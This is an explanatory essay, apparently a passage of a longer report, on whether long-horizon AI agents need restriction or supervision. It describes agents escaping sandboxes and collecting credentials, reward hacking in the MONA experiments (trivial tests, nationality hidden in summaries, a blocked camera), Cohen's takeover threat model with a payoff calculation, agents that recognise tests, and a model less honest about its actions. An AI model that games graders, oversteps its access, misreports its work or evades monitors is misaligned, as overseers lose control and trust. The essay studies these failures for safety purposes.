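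Training that rewards finishing fits those cases better. Suppose an exercise can't be solved by permitted means, and 99 of 100 agents fail or give up while one breaks out and finds the answer. If the grader looks only at the answer, reinforcement learning makes every action in the successful attempt more likely, including the breakout. An agent that honestly reports that the exercise is impossible gets no more reward than one that fails.

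OpenAI found that training reinforced complex cheating, which increased during a run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face incident. It says this may have contributed to the incident. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a model trained never to give up treated its sandbox as another obstacle. But an agent trained to finish should not stop early, and the agents collecting 100 items did. The same training could produce both failures if it rewards whatever satisfies the grader, since an agent may then stop when the work looks complete and break limits when it doesn't.

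There is less evidence that the agent's objective itself changes. In the investment study, models that drifted more were more likely to describe their goal wrongly at the end, which is evidence that the older models' objective changed. Many newer models named the right goal but still failed to sell the old shares, which looks more like poor execution. The objective most plausibly changed in the agents that collected credentials for the group, although they may have expected the group's success to help with their own exercises.

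To separate the explanations, researchers could save a run just before the agent breaks a limit and continue it in several copies. If restating the limit stops the agent, it had probably lost that information. If the agent still breaks the limit, but respects it when allowed to report without penalty that the task is impossible, the pressure to finish is the likelier cause. In other copies, researchers could tell the agent that its task is over and that it has received full marks. If it keeps gathering access after that, it is pursuing something other than its task. The message has to be convincing, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident kept going even after they had the answer, but only because they doubted that it would count.

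Developers could test the role of training more directly. They could train two copies of a model on the same mixture of possible and impossible tasks, and give only one copy credit for correctly reporting that a task can't be done within its limits. If that copy broke fewer limits and still solved as many of the possible tasks, rewarding only success would be a cause of the overreach that developers can remove.

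## Should long-term planning be restricted or supervised?

Giving an agent credit for honestly reporting that a task is impossible would remove one reason for it to break its limits. Some researchers think planning far ahead gives agents a deeper reason to do so, which developers don't know how to remove. These researchers want governments to ban the most capable long-term planners. Companies that build agents would rather limit what the agents may do, monitor them closely and make sure people can stop them.

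### The case for restriction

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them. The paper defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time. Michael Cohen said on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024 that some such agents could be "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build a very capable one that is safe.

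The argument comes from an earlier paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). It assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and that it acts rationally when it is unsure, gathering information whenever the benefits outweigh the downsides. Both assumptions are hard to dispute for an advanced agent, since developers are trying to produce these abilities.

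The next premise is that the agent can't tell from its observations whether the goal is the reward itself or what the reward is meant to measure. Suppose the migration agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the billing tests pass. It might conclude that the goal is correct records, or that the goal is the arrival of the 1. If only correct records make the tests pass, everything it observes fits both hypotheses. The argument also assumes that experimenting doesn't take extreme resources. The agent could alter the test program once, leave the records wrong and see that the 1 still arrives.

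Finally, the agent must have some course of action that it expects would give it lasting control over its reward. It could then set the reward to the maximum, and the main remaining risk to that reward would be someone interrupting the agent. It could always make an interruption slightly less likely by using more resources. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as competition for energy, which could leave people without enough to grow food.

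A simple calculation shows why the length of the plan matters. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of r per step. An attempt to take control costs k steps without reward and succeeds with probability p. After that, the agent earns 1 per step if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Over T steps, the attempt pays if p(T − k) > rT. When p is greater than r, this means

T > pk / (p − r).

With r = 0.5, p = 0.8 and k = 100, the agent does better by making the attempt than by working honestly if it counts rewards more than about 267 steps ahead. An agent that counts only the next 200 steps does better by working honestly. If p is below r, honest work is better however far ahead the agent plans.

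Testing whether an agent would try to take control is difficult. An agent that has no real chance of taking control has no reason to try, and giving it a real chance would be dangerous. Testers can stage a false opportunity, but an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until its release. Cohen expects such tests to work for years and then fail with the first agent that recognises them.

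Cohen's proposed law would set capability limits using rough indicators, such as the amount of computation used in training and a list of dangerous abilities. It would exempt systems that only imitate people, and governments could relax it as safety research improved. Cohen accepts that the law would also stop some harmless systems. Another weakness of limiting training computation is that a better harness can let the same model act alone for much longer. *Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously.

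Enforcement would be difficult. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gave governments at most a 20% chance of preventing dangerous agents by law, and he chose that figure to be optimistic. A ban could still be worth attempting at those odds if he is right about the danger, but its supporters also need a plan in case someone breaks it.

### Planning without a long-term reward

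Another option is to keep the useful abilities and remove the long-term incentive. Cohen proposed an agent that talks to a person in a sealed room and receives no reward after the door opens. The agent may understand how its words will affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. He concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for work that requires frequent contact with the economy.

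Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, has no goals in the world. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The firm could ask how likely a command is to delete archived accounts, and the system would answer without preferring either outcome. But someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which command would best advance the migration and running each command it names. The firm also needs something to move its records, so Scientist AI would be most useful here as a check on an agent.

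Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the agent but change its training. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action according to

r + expected later rewards,

where r is the immediate reward. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, uses

r + A,

where A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. An agent with only immediate goals needn't learn how its world works, but the approval brings long-term effects back in, as far as the overseer understands them.

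Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this prevents reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which a bad program could pass. The agent trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate tests.

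In another experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low, but warned that an English applicant with the same income and expenses had little money left. The agent trained with MONA didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

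The third experiment used a grid world in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while one that optimised a single step and received accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

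The approval must not depend on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also calculated the approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the outcome. The agent then learned to write summaries that influenced the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

This independence also limits what the agent can learn. Under MONA, the migration agent would learn to convert a small batch first only if the overseer already saw the value of doing so. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first thought was a mistake and later called brilliant. MONA would probably never have taught AlphaGo to play that move.

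MONA also can't prevent harm that takes a single step, such as deleting the old table, if the overseer wrongly approves it. The two language-model experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps, so they don't show how much performance an agent would lose over hundreds of steps. Farquhar and colleagues see the method as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and don't recommend it for current systems.

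### The case for supervision

A supervised migration agent could plan the whole weekend, but the firm would limit the actions it could take. The firm could give the agent a database account with no right to delete archived rows. It could also make a backup before the deletion and require a manager to approve the exact command after seeing how many rows it would remove. These measures don't depend on the agent's goals. In the calculation above, they lower p, the chance that an attempt to take control succeeds.

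OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company supervises its models. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is less certain how a model will behave. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to find gaps in the isolation. Once employees start using a model for practical work, it needs wider access, so safety depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

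OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a piece of work is safe enough to proceed. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls them a goal and admits they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look at the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff should pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation it covers.

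Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new safeguards, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. This was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying that incident, so a new kind of incident would be a better test.

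In September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They ended it by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

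In November, OpenAI announced a halting system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has an identifier, which the software running the model checks before producing any output. Once someone cancels the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose access to their models. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's other programs may keep running, and that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

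A system like this could interrupt an intrusion that takes 30 hours, but a database can delete a table in less than 35 seconds. Irreversible actions therefore still need approval beforehand, even when the agent can be halted.

Supervision can also stop a release. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Tests can evidently still reveal bad tendencies in current models, though Cohen worries about models that recognise the tests.

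### Can people review runs of thousands of steps?

Having a person read every step isn't practical. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take 83 hours. OpenAI therefore has models read the full transcripts and call in people when something looks wrong.

Even a good filter can leave people with a lot of work. Suppose that 2 of the 10,000 steps are harmful, and that the filter catches 95% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will flag about 100 harmless steps and 1.9 harmful ones, so about one alert in 54 will be real. At five minutes per alert, the review would take more than eight hours, and a reviewer who has dismissed 50 false alarms may dismiss a real one too.

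Asking for approval only before irreversible actions is more manageable. The migration has one such action, and a manager can spend an hour reviewing it. But the command may not show the manager that the first sub-agent misread the dates on Friday. Approval based only on the agent's summary adds little protection, so the request should include evidence that the harness collected independently, such as a comparison of the converted dates with the originals.

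Cohen doesn't trust a chain of AI models to oversee an agent, arguing that an agent capable of taking control could offer the overseers more reward than people can. His argument assumes that the overseers also pursue reward above all else, a premise that critics dispute for the agent itself. The UK AI Security Institute finds that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Research on these questions is thin. In the first stage of their survey, Chen and colleagues collected 1,419 papers on long tasks, but only 10 dealt mainly with oversight, reliability or the theory of why agents fail. They found more only when they later searched for these topics specifically.

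### Can a world model certify that an action is safe?

A world model could help by predicting harm before the agent acts. In Bengio's design, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the harness would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit.

The limit has to depend on the length of the run. Small risks add up over a run just as small error rates do, so 500 actions that each carry a 0.1% chance of serious harm give a 39% chance of serious harm at least once. To keep the risk for the whole run below 1%, the limit would have to average about 0.002% per action. Most actions in a migration carry far less risk than that, so the harness could instead set a total risk budget for the run and let the deletion use most of it. But the world model would still have to distinguish between very small probabilities, and a model trained on successful deletions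 is likely to get these wrong.

There is little evidence on how well such checks prevent harm. PAWM's warnings helped Claude complete more tasks, but that experiment didn't measure how many harmful actions the warnings stopped or missed. A check could help an agent complete more tasks and still miss a rare disaster.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, again including Bengio and Russell, set out an approach called "guaranteed safe AI", which goes further than a warning. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof, or at least a checkable bound on the probability of harm. A proof can cover situations that nobody has tested. Testing alone would require about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the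 failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

But a proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. If the model leaves out the fact that archived accounts share a table with active ones, the verifier could correctly prove that a deletion is safe in the model, and the firm would still lose the accounts. Li and colleagues note that world models written as programs are more reproducible and enforce rules better than descriptions in ordinary language, whose correctness often depends on interpretation. Programs are well suited to modelling databases and file systems, where the rules are exact, but much less suited to modelling customers and suppliers. The language models that Ni and colleagues tested also predicted poorly when the outcome depended on other players.

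World models are therefore good enough to certify some narrow limits, but not a whole weekend of the agent's work. The firm could plausibly prove that the agent's database account can't delete rows marked as archived. This proof needs a model of the database's permissions but no forecast of what the agent or the customers will do. It would hold however far ahead the agent plans, as long as the agent can't change the permissions and the rows are marked correctly. Proving that the migration will do the firm no harm would require modeling the billing program, the customers and everything else that might go wrong.

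### Does the argument for restriction apply to today's agents?

In 2024, Cohen called chatbots weak reinforcement learners that owed most of their ability to imitating human text. Agents have since had much more training on the results of long tasks, so they are closer to the systems he has in mind. But a training attempt usually ends when the task does, so the agent gets no reward for keeping control afterwards. Permanent control is therefore a less likely goal than cheating on the current task. A task of several hundred steps is still long enough for cheating to increase the agent's reward.

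Critics object that training on reward reinforces whatever behaviour earned the reward, which might be careful work, so it doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward. In his essay, Cohen replies with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, each 50 times. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each game and then pursue it. Cohen thinks an agent that has learned this strategy would use it elsewhere too.

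This shows that a general agent has to work out what counts as success, but not that it would prefer a false signal of success to real success when it understands the difference. A language model has also learned from its training text that a firm wants correct records, and may give little weight to the idea that only the number matters. No observation can refute that idea, but an agent that considers it unlikely has little reason to act on it.

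The Hugging Face incident gives some support to each side. The agents worked hard to get answers that would satisfy a grader, and some kept going because of what they believed it would check, as Cohen's account of reward would suggest. But OpenAI's account doesn't describe them trying to secure their reward permanently or to stop people from shutting them down. Cohen doesn't think human-level AI could take over the world, though he thinks it could help build systems that could.

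His argument therefore does little to justify banning today's agents, but it gives stronger support to deciding in advance which abilities would justify stopping. Supporters of supervision can accept this and still disagree about where the limit should be. OpenAI has delayed training and withheld a model without any law requiring it to, but companies can change limits they set for themselves.

### Findings that should change minds

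Researchers could test Cohen and his colleagues' main premise, that advanced planners will seek control of their reward, by training copies of a capable model to optimise over 1, 10 or 100 steps, or over the whole task. Each copy would have a way to tamper with its grader, and a hidden test would measure the quality of its work. If tampering increased with the horizon, and continued after the agents were told convincingly that their score was final, supporters of supervision should take the case for restriction more seriously. If capable agents did not tamper at any horizon, even when it was easy and would clearly raise their score, Cohen and his colleagues should have less confidence in their premise.

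The same experiment would measure how much performance agents lose under MONA. If agents trained over short horizons with good approval finished nearly as many long tasks, developers could give up long-term rewards with little loss, and regulators could restrict a training method instead of a whole class of agents. If they finished far fewer, companies would have a strong incentive to evade such a rule.

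Supervision needs tests that its designers can't prepare for. An outside team could hide harmful actions in recordings of long runs, without telling the monitors' operators what to look for, and repeat this with each new model. If the monitors caught all of 300 independent cases, the developer could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of such cases. If they missed more cases with each more capable model, or staff again took hours to act on a correct alert, the developer should stop giving its agents longer tasks and wider access until it fixed the problem. A good record would justify more autonomy for agents similar to those tested, but it couldn't answer Cohen's objection about a future agent that recognises the test. That would take evidence about why an agent behaves well, such as a reliable reading of its goals from its internal activity.
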